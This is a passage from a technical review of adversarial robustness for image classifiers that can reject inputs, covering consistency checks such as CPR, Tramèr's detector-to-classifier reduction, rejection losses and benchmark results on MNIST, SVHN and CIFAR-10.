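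On MNIST, δ is 1/3, so at α = 1 the bound depends on the base model's robust error at a budget of 0.4, although Chen and colleagues trained those models for 0.3. When they attacked the same kinds of model at 0.4, with low-confidence rejection instead of the consistency check, the error was 100%. The theorem therefore guarantees no protection at α = 1, which is consistent with accuracy falling to 0.4% at that setting in one of their tests.

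### Why the bound cannot be improved in general

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, one of class A and one of class B, at a distance of (1 + α)ε from each other. Consider the point between them that is αε from A and ε from B. If a system classifies this point as A, it makes an error on B. If it classifies the point as B or rejects it, it makes an error on A, since a rejection this close to A counts as an error. Every system therefore has an error of at least 50%.

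A base model that puts the boundary exactly halfway makes no errors at any budget below (1 + α)ε/2. At exactly (1 + α)ε/2, an attacker can reach the halfway point from either side. The base model assigns that point to one of the two classes, so it errs on exactly one of the data points. Its robust error is 50%, which is also the minimum for any system with rejection. A bound that used a smaller budget would be false for this data.

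Chen and colleagues give a different example, but it relies on a point at αε/4 that their distribution leaves out, and the probabilities add up to less than 1. Adding that point with the missing probability and the label +1 makes the example work.

Neither example closely resembles the image datasets. At a budget of 8/255, the two-point example needs images from different classes that are at most 16 pixel steps apart. The closest pair from different classes that Yang and colleagues found in the CIFAR-10 training set is about 54 steps apart. The examples show that no better bound can hold for all data, but one might still hold for images with classes this far apart.

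### Turning a detector back into a classifier

Tramèr had already proved the case α = 0, δ = 1/2 as Theorem 5 of his paper. If a classifier has a robust error of β at ε/2, adding a check with radius ε/2 gives a detector whose robust error with detection at ε is at most β. However, the detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

His Theorem 4 goes the other way. It starts with any detector, whether or not it uses a consistency check, and builds a classifier that always answers. If the detector has a robust error with detection of β at ε, the classifier has a robust error of at most β at ε/2. It works as follows:

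1. Run the detector on the received image. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for any image that the detector accepts, and return the class of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random class.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by up to ε/2, and the detector is robust on that image at ε. The detector accepts the clean image, which lies within ε/2 of the received one, so there is at least one accepted image for the search to find. Any image it finds, even if it isn't the clean one, is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image. The detector never accepts a wrong class within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right. Accuracy on clean images cannot fall, because the classifier uses the detector's answer whenever there is one.

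Together, the two theorems imply that detection at ε and classification at ε/2 are equivalent if computing time is unlimited. Allowing a system to reject inputs therefore exactly doubles the size of the perturbation it can handle.

### The link to error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares his construction to minimum distance decoding, which corrects a damaged message by choosing the nearest valid one. Clean images are like the valid messages (codewords), and adversarial examples are like the damaged ones.

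The simplest code repeats each bit three times, so the only codewords are 000 and 111. If one or two bits flip, the result is not a codeword, so the receiver can detect the error. If only one bit flips, the receiver can also correct it. For example, 010 is closer to 000 than to 111. If two bits flip, 000 can become 011, which the receiver would wrongly correct to 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. Any code can detect twice as many errors as it can correct if its codewords are far enough apart, and the same reasoning applied to images gives the factor of two in Theorem 4.

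The designer of a code chooses codewords that are far apart and gives the receiver the full list, but the designer of a classifier has no such list of clean images. The construction must therefore use the detector to search for an image that could be clean.

### Distances for which the theorems fail

Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric, which is any measure of distance that obeys a few basic rules. One of these rules is the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Theorem 4 requires only this rule. The proof of Theorem 5 also requires a midpoint, a point within ε/2 of both the clean and the attacked image, which does not exist under every metric.

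The three-bit code is a counterexample if distance is the number of flipped bits. A majority vote over the three bits classifies correctly after any change of up to 1.5 bits, which means at most one flip. By Theorem 5, adding a check with radius 1.5 should give a detector robust to three flips. But three flips turn 000 into 111, and every string within one flip of 111 also has a majority of ones, so the check accepts the wrong class. The check misses the error because no string is within one flip of both 000 and 111.

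Under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, the average of two images is always halfway between them, so the problem does not arise. Chen and colleagues avoid it by assuming a norm from the start.

Neither proof works for adversarial patches, where an attacker alters one connected area of an image. Tramèr notes that the usual measure, the number of adjacent pixels changed, breaks the triangle inequality. Two small patches in opposite corners, for example, add up to a change that no small patch covers.

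### Carrying impossibility results over to detectors

Theorem 4 also extends negative results from classifiers to detectors. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can be robust at ε, then no detector with that clean accuracy can be robust at 2ε, because Theorem 4 would turn such a detector into a classifier robust at ε. Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off between clean and robust accuracy therefore applies to detectors too, at twice the perturbation size. In the earlier example with 1,000 weak features, the trade-off appears at shifts of 0.2 for classifiers, so it applies at shifts of 0.4 for detectors.

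Tramèr's paper gives the detector's budget as ε/2 instead of 2ε, a much stronger claim that does not follow from the theorem. If two points of different classes are 1.5ε apart, no classifier is robust on both at ε, because some points are within ε of both. But a detector can be robust on both at ε/2, because no point is that close to both.

According to Tramèr, the same reasoning applies to proofs that robust learning needs more training data than ordinary learning. It does not apply to proofs that robust learning takes too much computation, because the classifier in Theorem 4 is itself slow.

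### How much the missing computation matters

The search in Theorem 4 is hard because a neural network's output changes in complicated ways as the image changes. There may be an accepted image within ε/2 that no practical method can find. If the detector is a consistency check, the search is even harder, because testing each candidate requires another search.

Theorem 4 needs no extra training data. It uses the trained detector unchanged and adds computation only when classifying an image. Tramèr argues that this makes the result informative despite the slow search, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its failures are on new images. For one artificial task, other researchers have proved that a more robust classifier needs more data, no matter how much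 computation is available.

Tramèr asks readers to compare two hypothetical claims. The first is that a classifier reaches 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, when the best known figure without extra data was about 79%. The second is that a detector reaches 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the first claim, but the second implies that an equally accurate, though slow, classifier exists. He used this comparison to question the results of published detectors.

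His argument assumes that slow methods cannot make classifiers much more robust, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is true. If it is false, a detector could be as good as its makers claim without implying any advance in practical classification. He considers an efficient version of the reduction the main open problem, and thinks his own approach is unlikely to lead to one.

Going from a classifier to a detector takes less computation. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) builds a detector from a defence that answers correctly under attack. A secret coin toss decides whether the detector flags disagreements between the defence's answers and those of a published model, or passes on the defence's own warnings. The detector is about as large as the defence's training and inference procedures combined. This method works for classification because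 two different classes cannot both be right, but it does not extend to generative tasks, where a different answer is not necessarily wrong.

An exact search for disagreement still takes a lot of computation, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) dismisses Tramèr's construction as impractical to deploy for that reason. The paper instead uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

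### Testing the factor of two

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, tested whether a PGD search could achieve what Theorem 5 promises. They trained networks for a budget of 4/255, added a consistency check, and attacked them at 8/255. For comparison, they also trained and attacked networks without a check at each of the two budgets. The table gives robust accuracy, with rejection of attacked images allowed in the last column:

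| Dataset and network | No check, 8/255 | No check, 4/255 | With check, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The last two columns are almost identical, as Theorem 5 would suggest for an ideal check with radius ε/2. But Palumbo and colleagues give ε/4 as the radius for their systems with rejection. If they used ε/4 here, the theory guarantees only the base model's accuracy at 6/255, which is normally lower than its accuracy at 4/255. The match would then be closer than the theory guarantees, and a stronger attack might find more errors.

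Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. On one fixed CIFAR-10 model with a consistency check, it was 59.2% under AutoAttack and 45.8% under an attack that also tried to stay away from the boundary.

The gains in the table also depend on the baseline. The second network reached only 42.9% without a check, but the paper lists another WideResNet-28-10, trained by a different group, that reaches 67.3% at the same budget without rejecting any inputs. Better training improved this architecture more than the check did, although a defender could combine the two.

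### Training on the attacked images

Palumbo and colleagues then combined rejection with transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test images, possibly already attacked, before it chooses a model. Their method, TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection), runs adversarial training on the labelled training images. In the second half of training, it also includes the test images, using the model's own predictions as labels. It then applies a consistency check with a radius of ε/4.

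The theory uses a radius of ε/3 and another version of the midpoint argument. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image x by at most ε to x″, and let q be the point a third of the way from x to x″. If the model gives the right class everywhere within ε/3 of q, then it also gives the right class at some point within ε/3 of x″, because q and x″ are at most 2ε/3 apart. If the check accepts x″, the model gives x″ the same class as that point, so its answer is right.

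A suitable model exists if some classifier in the family under consideration makes no errors within 2ε/3 of the clean images. An earlier guarantee for transduction without rejection required a classifier with no errors within 2ε. But the learner has access to x″ and not q, so it has to look for a model whose predictions stay the same within the full radius ε around x″, and it may not find one. In general, Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee success only under the stricter 2ε condition.

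On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they obtained these results with ResNet-20 networks:

| Defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| Best method with transduction only | 54.1% |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 63.4% |
| TLDR | 73.9% |

With the larger WideResNet-28-10, TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best fixed models without rejection listed in the paper.

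Most of TLDR's gain seems to come from rejection. When Palumbo and colleagues removed only the training on test images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.9% to 72.5%. Removing only the rejection check lowered it to 51.6%, the same as removing both. On MNIST, training on the test images slightly reduced accuracy.

The 72.5% is also well above the table's 63.4% for adversarial training with rejection, although neither system trained on test images. The attacker had the finished model in the 63.4% test, but in the 72.5% test had to submit the images before the defender trained the final model, and could only practise on similar models. Much of TLDR's lead over fixed models may therefore come from denying the attacker access to the final model, which a defender with a fixed, published model cannot do.

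The defender also has to train a new model for every batch of test images, which takes up to twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. Palumbo and colleagues suggest batches about as large as the training set to spread this computation over more images, so the method suits applications that don't need immediate predictions. They describe their PGD check as a step towards the efficient reduction that Tramèr left open, but it only covers building a detector from a classifier. How to build a fast classifier from a detector is still unsolved.

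## What does a larger radius gain, and what does it cost?

A consistency check with radius ρ makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong answer accepted, but easier to cause a rejection. For a correctly classified image with margin m, the attacker must move the image at least m + ρ to get a wrong answer accepted, but only m − ρ to cause a rejection. If m is no larger than ρ, the image is rejected without being moved.

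A larger ρ therefore accepts fewer errors but rejects more clean and slightly altered images. With a radius of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, an attacker cannot get a wrong answer accepted for an image with a margin of 7/255, but can get the image rejected with a change of 5/255. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a rejection does.

### Putting a price on rejection

The older approach assigns the same loss to every rejection. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) sets out a version in which an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, between 0 and 0.5. The best policy is then Chow's rule, which rejects an input if its highest class probability, p, is below 1 − c. Answering has an average loss of 1 − p and rejecting has a loss of c, so at c = 0.1 the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.9. The rule relies on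 accurate probabilities, but an attacker can make a network assign a high probability to a wrong class.

Chen and colleagues instead let the price depend on how far the attacker has moved the image. Their reasoning is that a system ought to classify a barely altered image, while rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one. They write ℓ(r) for the loss from rejecting an image at distance r from the clean original, and use two forms of it:

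$$\text{step: }\ \ell(r)=\mathbf{1}\{r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\}\qquad\qquad \text{ramp: }\ \ell(r)=\Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^t$$

The step loss penalises a rejection as much as an error when the input is within a distance α₀ε of the clean image, and not at all beyond that. Under the ramp loss, the penalty falls gradually from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the edge of the perturbation budget, and a larger t makes it fall faster. These penalties serve only to evaluate the system. It cannot use them to decide what to reject, because it never sees the clean image and so does not know the input's distance r from it.

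The total robust loss combines both kinds of failure:

$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)}\big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\ \vee\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\big)\Big]$$

Here d is the distance between the two images and ∨ picks the larger of two numbers. An image contributes a loss of 1 if the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted anywhere within the budget. Otherwise, the nearest rejected version sets the loss, because the loss for a rejection never increases with distance.

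With a budget of 8/255, a radius of 2/255 and a linear ramp (t = 1), an image with a margin of 7/255 has its nearest rejection at 5/255 and contributes 3/8. Without the check it would contribute 1. An image with a margin of 9/255 contributes 1/8 with the check and 0 without it.

There is no need to run new attacks for every price. Let s(α) be the robust error with rejection at α. Chen and colleagues prove that the total loss is s(α₀) for a step loss, and for a ramp loss it is

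$$L=t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

The loss is a weighted average of the error over all values of α. When t = 1, all values count equally, so the loss is the area under the error curve. Values above α = 0.5 carry half of the total weight when t = 1, a quarter when t = 2 and a sixteenth when t = 4. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve, from which readers can calculate the loss for their own application.

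### An example with evenly spread margins

Suppose a base model makes no errors on clean images and its margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2ε. Half the images have a margin below ε, so the model's robust error is 50%. Now add a check with radius ρ = δε, where δ is at most 0.5, and assume flat boundaries and a perfect search.

The check rejects clean images with margins up to δε, which is a share of δ/2. An attacker can get a wrong answer accepted for margins up to (1 − δ)ε, a share of (1 − δ)/2, and can cause at least a rejection for margins up to (1 + δ)ε, a share of (1 + δ)/2. For three radii this gives:

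| | No check | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images rejected | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Error at α = 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Error at α = 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Error at α = 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Total loss, linear ramp | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| Total loss, ramp with t = 4 | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.35 |

The error at α = 0 falls by exactly as much as the error at α = 1 rises. The linear ramp lies between these two extremes, and its total loss is

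$$L(\delta)=\frac{1-\delta}{2}+\delta^2$$

The fraction is the loss from accepted errors. The δ² is the loss from images for which the attacker can cause only a rejection. These images make up a share δ of the total, and the average loss on each is δ. The sum is smallest at δ = 0.25. At δ = 0.5, the loss from rejections equals the loss prevented by avoiding errors, so the system does no better than the base model.

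A larger radius is better when the penalty falls faster with distance. The best δ is 0.25 for t = 1, about 0.35 for t = 2 and about 0.42 for t = 4. It never exceeds 0.5, because beyond that point the check rejects clean images that no attacker could have turned into accepted errors.

### When most inputs are not under attack

In the table, raising δ from 0 to 0.25 makes the system reject one clean image in eight, but the error at α = 0 only goes down. An attacker could already have caused an accepted error on each of those images, so they already counted as failures. The total robust loss has the same property. It assumes that someone attacks every input, which is true of few real systems.

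Suppose instead that attackers alter only a fraction q of the inputs, and that every rejection costs c, whatever the distance. In the same example, the check adds a loss of cδ/2 on the untouched images. On the attacked ones it saves δ/2 in accepted errors and adds cδ in provoked rejections. Weighting the two groups by 1 − q and q, the check pays only if

$$c<\frac{q}{1+q}$$

If every input is under attack, the check is worthwhile only when the penalty for a rejection is less than half the penalty for an error. That fraction must be below an eleventh if one input in ten is attacked, and below a hundredth if one in a hundred is. The condition doesn't depend on the radius, so with fixed penalties and evenly spread margins, the best choice is either ρ = ε/2 or no check at all.

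These thresholds are probably too strict for a real model. Adversarial training leaves fewer images with very small margins than the example assumes, and the check will catch some of the errors a real base model makes on clean images.

### CPR's results on clean and attacked images

Chen and colleagues tested CPR on two small networks, LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-20 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They measured clean accuracy on 9,000 test images and robustness on 1,000 of them, and kept another 1,000 for choosing settings. Each of their own attacks ran for 200 steps from several starting points, with three step sizes, and they counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded. They ran every experiment once. With 1,000 images, a result near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

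The table shows the outcomes per 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, then robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 8/255. The "Confidence" system rejects an image if the base model's highest class probability is below a threshold.

| System | Right | Wrong | Rejected | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8 | 15.2 | 0 | 47.6% |
| with confidence | 78.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 50.0% |
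| with CPR | 80.5 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 56.7% |
| TRADES | 82.1 | 17.9 | 0 | 48.7% |
| with confidence | 78.3 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 50.0% |
| with CPR | 78.0 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 57.1% |

With adversarial training, CPR rejected 9.57% of clean images and was right on 89.05% of the rest, compared with 84.84% for the base model on all clean images. It rejected about 5% of the images the base model got right and 35% of those it got wrong. Clean images that the model gets wrong evidently tend to lie near a boundary, so some rejections of clean images usefully prevent errors.

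*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the usual way to judge a classifier that can reject inputs, which is by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its accuracy on those inputs. CPR and the confidence threshold score similarly on these measures, with 90.4% coverage and 89.05% accuracy for CPR and 87.0% and 90.55% for the threshold. Under attack, CPR improves on the base model by 9.1 points, while the threshold improves on it by only 2.4. An attacker can beat the threshold with one point where the model is sure of a wrong class, but beating CPR requires a point where the wrong class also survives the defender's search.

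In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a better confidence score could help in principle. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and it classified 53.58% of the attacked images correctly. They then let a rejection rule discard at most 5% of the correctly classified images. Accuracy on the accepted images was 57.23% when the rule used ordinary confidence and 88.75% when it used the probability of the true class.

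Nobody can use the second rule, since it requires knowing the true class. But the gap shows that a defender who may discard only 5% of correct predictions could still gain a lot, and that the difficulty is finding the wrong ones. Pang and colleagues trained a small extra network to correct the confidence towards the true-class probability. This raised accuracy on accepted images from 57.30% to 58.21% under a 100-step attack. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests, the same method rejected 12.09% of clean images and reached 48.8% robust accuracy with detection, slightly below the accuracy reached with plain confidence.

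### Rejections that an attacker provokes

Some attackers would be satisfied with a rejection. For example, if a person has to review every rejected image, an attacker could flood the reviewers with slightly altered images. At α = 1, any rejection within the budget counts as an error.

Chen and colleagues wrote three attacks to provoke rejections. The simplest lowers the base model's confidence at the submitted image, on the assumption that the defender's search will then easily change the prediction. Another lowers it both there and at T(x), the neighbour that the search ends on. The third tries each class in turn, raising its probability at the submitted image and lowering it at T(x), so that the two predictions disagree. The table gives the result of whichever attack did most damage on its own:

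| Dataset and training | Base model | CPR, α = 0 | CPR, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 84.7% | 96.1% | 12.3% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% | 95.8% | 0.4% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 45.1% | 55.8% | 42.6% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 47.6% | 56.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% | 57.1% | 45.9% |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, CPR gains 8 to 11 points at α = 0 and loses only 1 to 3 at α = 1. On MNIST, where the radius is a larger share of the budget, it loses nearly everything at α = 1.

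The small losses measured on SVHN and CIFAR-10 may be underestimates. A consistency check can reject a right answer but cannot correct a wrong one, so CPR's accuracy at α = 1 cannot exceed the base model's robust accuracy. Yet on SVHN with TRADES, two of the three attacks left CPR at 56.1% and 54.3%, above the base model's 52.0%. Those two attacks must have missed images that the system gets wrong or rejects somewhere within the perturbation budget. The third attack, which left CPR at 51.0%, may have missed some too.

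The gain and the loss are also hard to reconcile. If the boundaries were flat and the search perfect, the gain at α = 0 on CIFAR-10 would be the share of images with margins between 6.6/255 and 8/255, and the loss at α = 1 would be the share with margins between 8/255 and 9.4/255. With adversarial training, the gain is 9.1 points and the loss is 3.2 points, so the first band would hold almost three times as many images as the equally wide band next to it.

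Curved boundaries could explain part of this. When a wrong class occupies only thin regions, an attacker has more trouble getting it accepted, which increases the gain. Weak attacks would also explain it, because they would make CPR look more accurate than it is at α = 0, at α = 1, or both.

### When the base model does better alone

The ramp losses show when MNIST's provoked rejections matter. These are the total losses for the TRADES model, with lower being better:

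| Ramp | No rejection | Confidence | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 0.107 | 0.095 | 0.292 |
| t = 2 | 0.107 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| t = 3 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| t = 4 | 0.107 | 0.065 | 0.058 |

Under the linear ramp, adding CPR nearly triples the loss. CPR starts to outperform no rejection at t = 3 and the confidence threshold only at t = 4, when rejections of heavily perturbed images hardly count. Chen and colleagues name t = 2 as the one exception to CPR's lead in their main comparison, but their additional results include two more, t = 1 and t = 3. They explain the t = 2 result by saying that small perturbations of MNIST digits are easy to classify, while CPR tends to reject large ones.

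The figure of 0.292 is uncertain because Chen and colleagues measured the error at ten values of α, none between 0.5 and 1, and joined the points with straight lines. About nine tenths of the 0.292 comes from the interval between 0.5 and 1. If the base model stays accurate up to a distance of 0.3 and fails soon after, the error would jump near α = 2/3, and the true loss would be closer to 0.36.

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, CPR had a lower loss than the confidence threshold with the same base model for every step and ramp function tested. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the linear ramp loss was 0.457 for CPR, 0.507 for the confidence threshold and 0.513 without rejection. At α = 0, CPR led the confidence threshold by 7 to 10 points on these datasets, compared with 2 to 5 on MNIST. Its lead on these datasets also depends much less on how heavily rejections are penalised.

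### CCAT: few clean rejections, many nearby ones

A system that rejects few clean images may still reject many slightly altered ones. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) is the clearest example. It trains a network on clean and attacked images, with softened labels for the attacked ones, so that the network learns to give them low confidence. The system then rejects low-confidence images. The aim is to generalise to attacks not used in training.

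On clean CIFAR-10 images CCAT looks excellent. It rejects 9.12% of them and classifies 93.18% of the rest correctly, which makes 84.7 right answers in every 100, as many as the adversarially trained model gives without rejecting anything. But it also rejects images that someone has barely touched, and the step losses show how quickly this happens:

| Rejection is an error up to | CCAT, MNIST | CPR, MNIST | CCAT, CIFAR-10 | CPR, CIFAR-10 |
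|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean image only | 0.168 | 0.039 | 0.723 | 0.433 |
| 1% of the budget | 0.172 | 0.039 | 0.729 | 0.433 |
| 5% of the budget | 0.926 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 0.433 |
| 10% of the budget | 1.000 | 0.040 | 1.000 | 0.433 |

The CPR columns are for the adversarially trained base models. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget is 0.4/255, less than half the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Even so, a perturbation within that limit can make CCAT reject any image on which it had not already failed. On MNIST, the same is true for a perturbation within 0.03.

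A consistency check can behave like this only if the base model's margins are tiny, because it rejects some version within distance r of an image only if that image's margin is at most r + ρ. Accordingly, CPR's CIFAR-10 loss stays at 0.433 from α = 0 to α = 0.2, the largest step listed.

CCAT's robust accuracy also depended heavily on the attack. Chen and colleagues first used the kind of PGD attack that CCAT's inventors had used, and then an attack that searches for high-confidence wrong answers. At the budgets used in training, the change of attack lowered robust accuracy with detection from 88.5% to 83.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 45.3% on SVHN and from 43.7% to 27.7% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 27.7% is about 20 points below the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training without rejection.

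### How Chen and colleagues chose the radius

In theory, the best radius at α = 0 is half the attack budget, or 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues instead chose the radius by the share of correctly classified clean images that the check rejects, which gave 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. They limited this share to 5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1% on MNIST, and picked a radius that brought it close to the limit on their 1,000 validation images. Pang and colleagues use the same 5% convention for confidence thresholds.

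The candidate radii on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were 0.004, 0.005, 0.0055 and 0.006, all below a fifth of the budget, so these experiments do not test the theoretical optimum. On MNIST they ranged from 0.05 to 0.2, on both sides of half the budget. Chen and colleagues found that, as the theory predicts, a larger radius improved robustness at α = 0, lowered it at large α, and led to more rejections of clean images.

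The theoretical optimum counts a clean rejection only if an attacker could not have caused an error on the same image. This omission matters on real data, where Laidlaw and Feizi's system withheld 18% of its base model's right answers at a radius of 4/255. Under the 5% limit, the defender instead decides first how many right answers to give up, then takes as much protection as that allows.

The method is simple and needs only labelled clean images, with no knowledge of the attacker, but the estimate is rough when there are few images. If a model classifies about 850 of 1,000 validation images correctly, a 5% limit on withholding correct answers allows about 42 rejections, and chance alone would shift that number by six or seven. On the CIFAR-10 test images, CPR withheld 5.1% of correct answers, close to the 5% target, while the confidence threshold withheld about 7.1%.

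However, the limit does not control how many rejections an attacker can provoke. The check on the MNIST TRADES model rejected only 1.63% of clean images, yet its accuracy at α = 1 was 0.4%. A defender who expects attackers to try to cause rejections should measure s(α) at several distances before choosing a radius, and reduce the radius if the error rises at too small a distance.

A larger radius also requires more search steps or larger ones. Ten steps of 0.001 can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, which is enough for a radius of 0.0055 but not for 4/255 (about 0.0157). Reaching that radius would take at least 16 steps of the same size.

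### One radius for every image?

The 5% limit is an average, so the rejection rate can differ between classes. Suppose margins for ships are spread evenly up to 16/255 and margins for cats up to 8/255. A radius of 1.4/255 then rejects about 9% of clean ships and 18% of clean cats. A defender could make these rates equal by halving the radius whenever the model predicts "cat".

Setting a different radius for each class would make attacks easier. The radius would depend on the predicted class, which is normally the true class for a clean image but is the wrong class chosen by the attacker in a successful attack. Someone who turns a ship into a cat would have to go only 0.7/255 past the boundary instead of 1.4/255. Any image that an attacker can push into the class with the smallest radius would be protected only by that radius.

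Varying the penalty for rejection does not have this drawback, because the penalty is used only for scoring. The penalty could also depend on the image as well as the distance, since rejecting a slightly altered stop sign might be worse than rejecting a slightly altered parking sign. Chen and colleagues leave such losses to future work.

### The 2023 results next to stronger models

CPR's CIFAR-10 base models were ordinary for their size. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% robust accuracy for standard adversarial training of another small network, PreActResNet-18, at the same budget. This is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. If results for ResNet-20 vary as little, a gain of 9 points is far too large to be explained by chance variation between training runs.

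Better base models had already done much better than that. *VanillaBench* covers 98 CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255. The most robust reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. None of these models rejects inputs, so their figures are the same at every α. CPR's best result, 57.1%, is only a few points above their average, and it was measured with the system allowed to reject every attacked image. At α = 1, where rejection earns no credit, CPR scores 45.9%, well below the average.

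The models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that excludes defences with an optimisation loop, because such loops often make attacks harder to run without making the model more robust. CPR runs a PGD search for every prediction, so it would not qualify. Its results may still be correct, but they depend on Chen and colleagues' own adaptive attacks rather than the leaderboard's standard test.

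The comparison reflects the base models more than the check, which a defender could add to any of them. The best model's gain would depend on how many of its images have margins just below the budget, which can't be determined from robust accuracy at a single distance. The loss of accuracy on clean images is easier to estimate. Making the best model robust has already left its clean accuracy 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. A check that withheld 5% of the model's correct answers on clean images would lower it by another 4.7 points.

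Making the base model more robust can make rejection less effective. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many adversarial training methods under identical conditions. Several improved accuracy under attack but made the models worse at ranking their answers by uncertainty, so rejecting the least certain answers removed fewer errors. Their own method trains the network to keep both its prediction and its certainty stable under attack, and they report better results for both accuracy and uncertainty ranking.

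Sournac and colleagues rejected answers based on the spread of the class probabilities and did not search for a disagreeing neighbour, so their result applies directly only to methods like the confidence threshold. A consistency check faces an equivalent risk if a model's wrong answers under attack lie as far from the boundary as its right answers on clean images. The check would then withhold right and wrong answers at about the same rate at any radius.

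## Does a random or transformed neighbour work as well as a worst-case one?

Random neighbours are a poor way to detect a nearby decision boundary, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to it. Yet checks based on noise, blurring or rounding catch many attacks, even on ordinarily trained networks, where the worst-case check fails. Their results depend on how much of the surrounding space belongs to another class, while the worst-case search tests how near that class comes.

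### How far a random step gets

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance m. In d dimensions, a random step of length ρ typically moves only ρ/√d towards or away from the boundary, which is less than a worst-case step by the same factor as in the summing model. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.5, this distance is about 0.009.

If the boundary is 0.05 away, a perfect worst-case search would find it with a radius slightly above 0.05. A random step of length 0.5, ten times that distance, would cross it less than once in 50 million tries.

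*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this result to boundaries with small curvature, where a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to change the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the same scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights. With a margin of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the random perturbation would have to be about 28 long, which is half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

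The 2016 paper also covers a search for the worst perturbation within k random directions, which reduces the factor from √d to √(d/k). On CIFAR-10, using 100 directions reduces it from 55 to 5.5, so even a very restricted search does far better than a random step.

### Using enough noise to reach the boundary

A defender can compensate with larger steps and more of them. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Its component towards a flat boundary also has standard deviation σ, so a noisy copy crosses a boundary at distance m with probability

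$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the check rejects an image if even one noisy copy gets a different class. With σ = 0.25, the chances of rejection are:

| Margin | 1 copy | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.13% | 13% | 74% |
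| 1.0 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% |

A perfect worst-case search has a sharp cut-off at ρ, but this check has a gradual one, at roughly two to three times σ. Adding copies raises the cut-off slowly, with the point of 90% rejection moving from 2σ for 100 copies to 2.8σ for 1,000.

The noise also moves each copy far from the original. At σ = 0.25, a typical copy is about 14 away in ℓ2 distance, which is 28 times a margin of 0.5, and a typical pixel value changes by dozens of steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The check will reject nearly every input unless the base model classifies such noisy images consistently.

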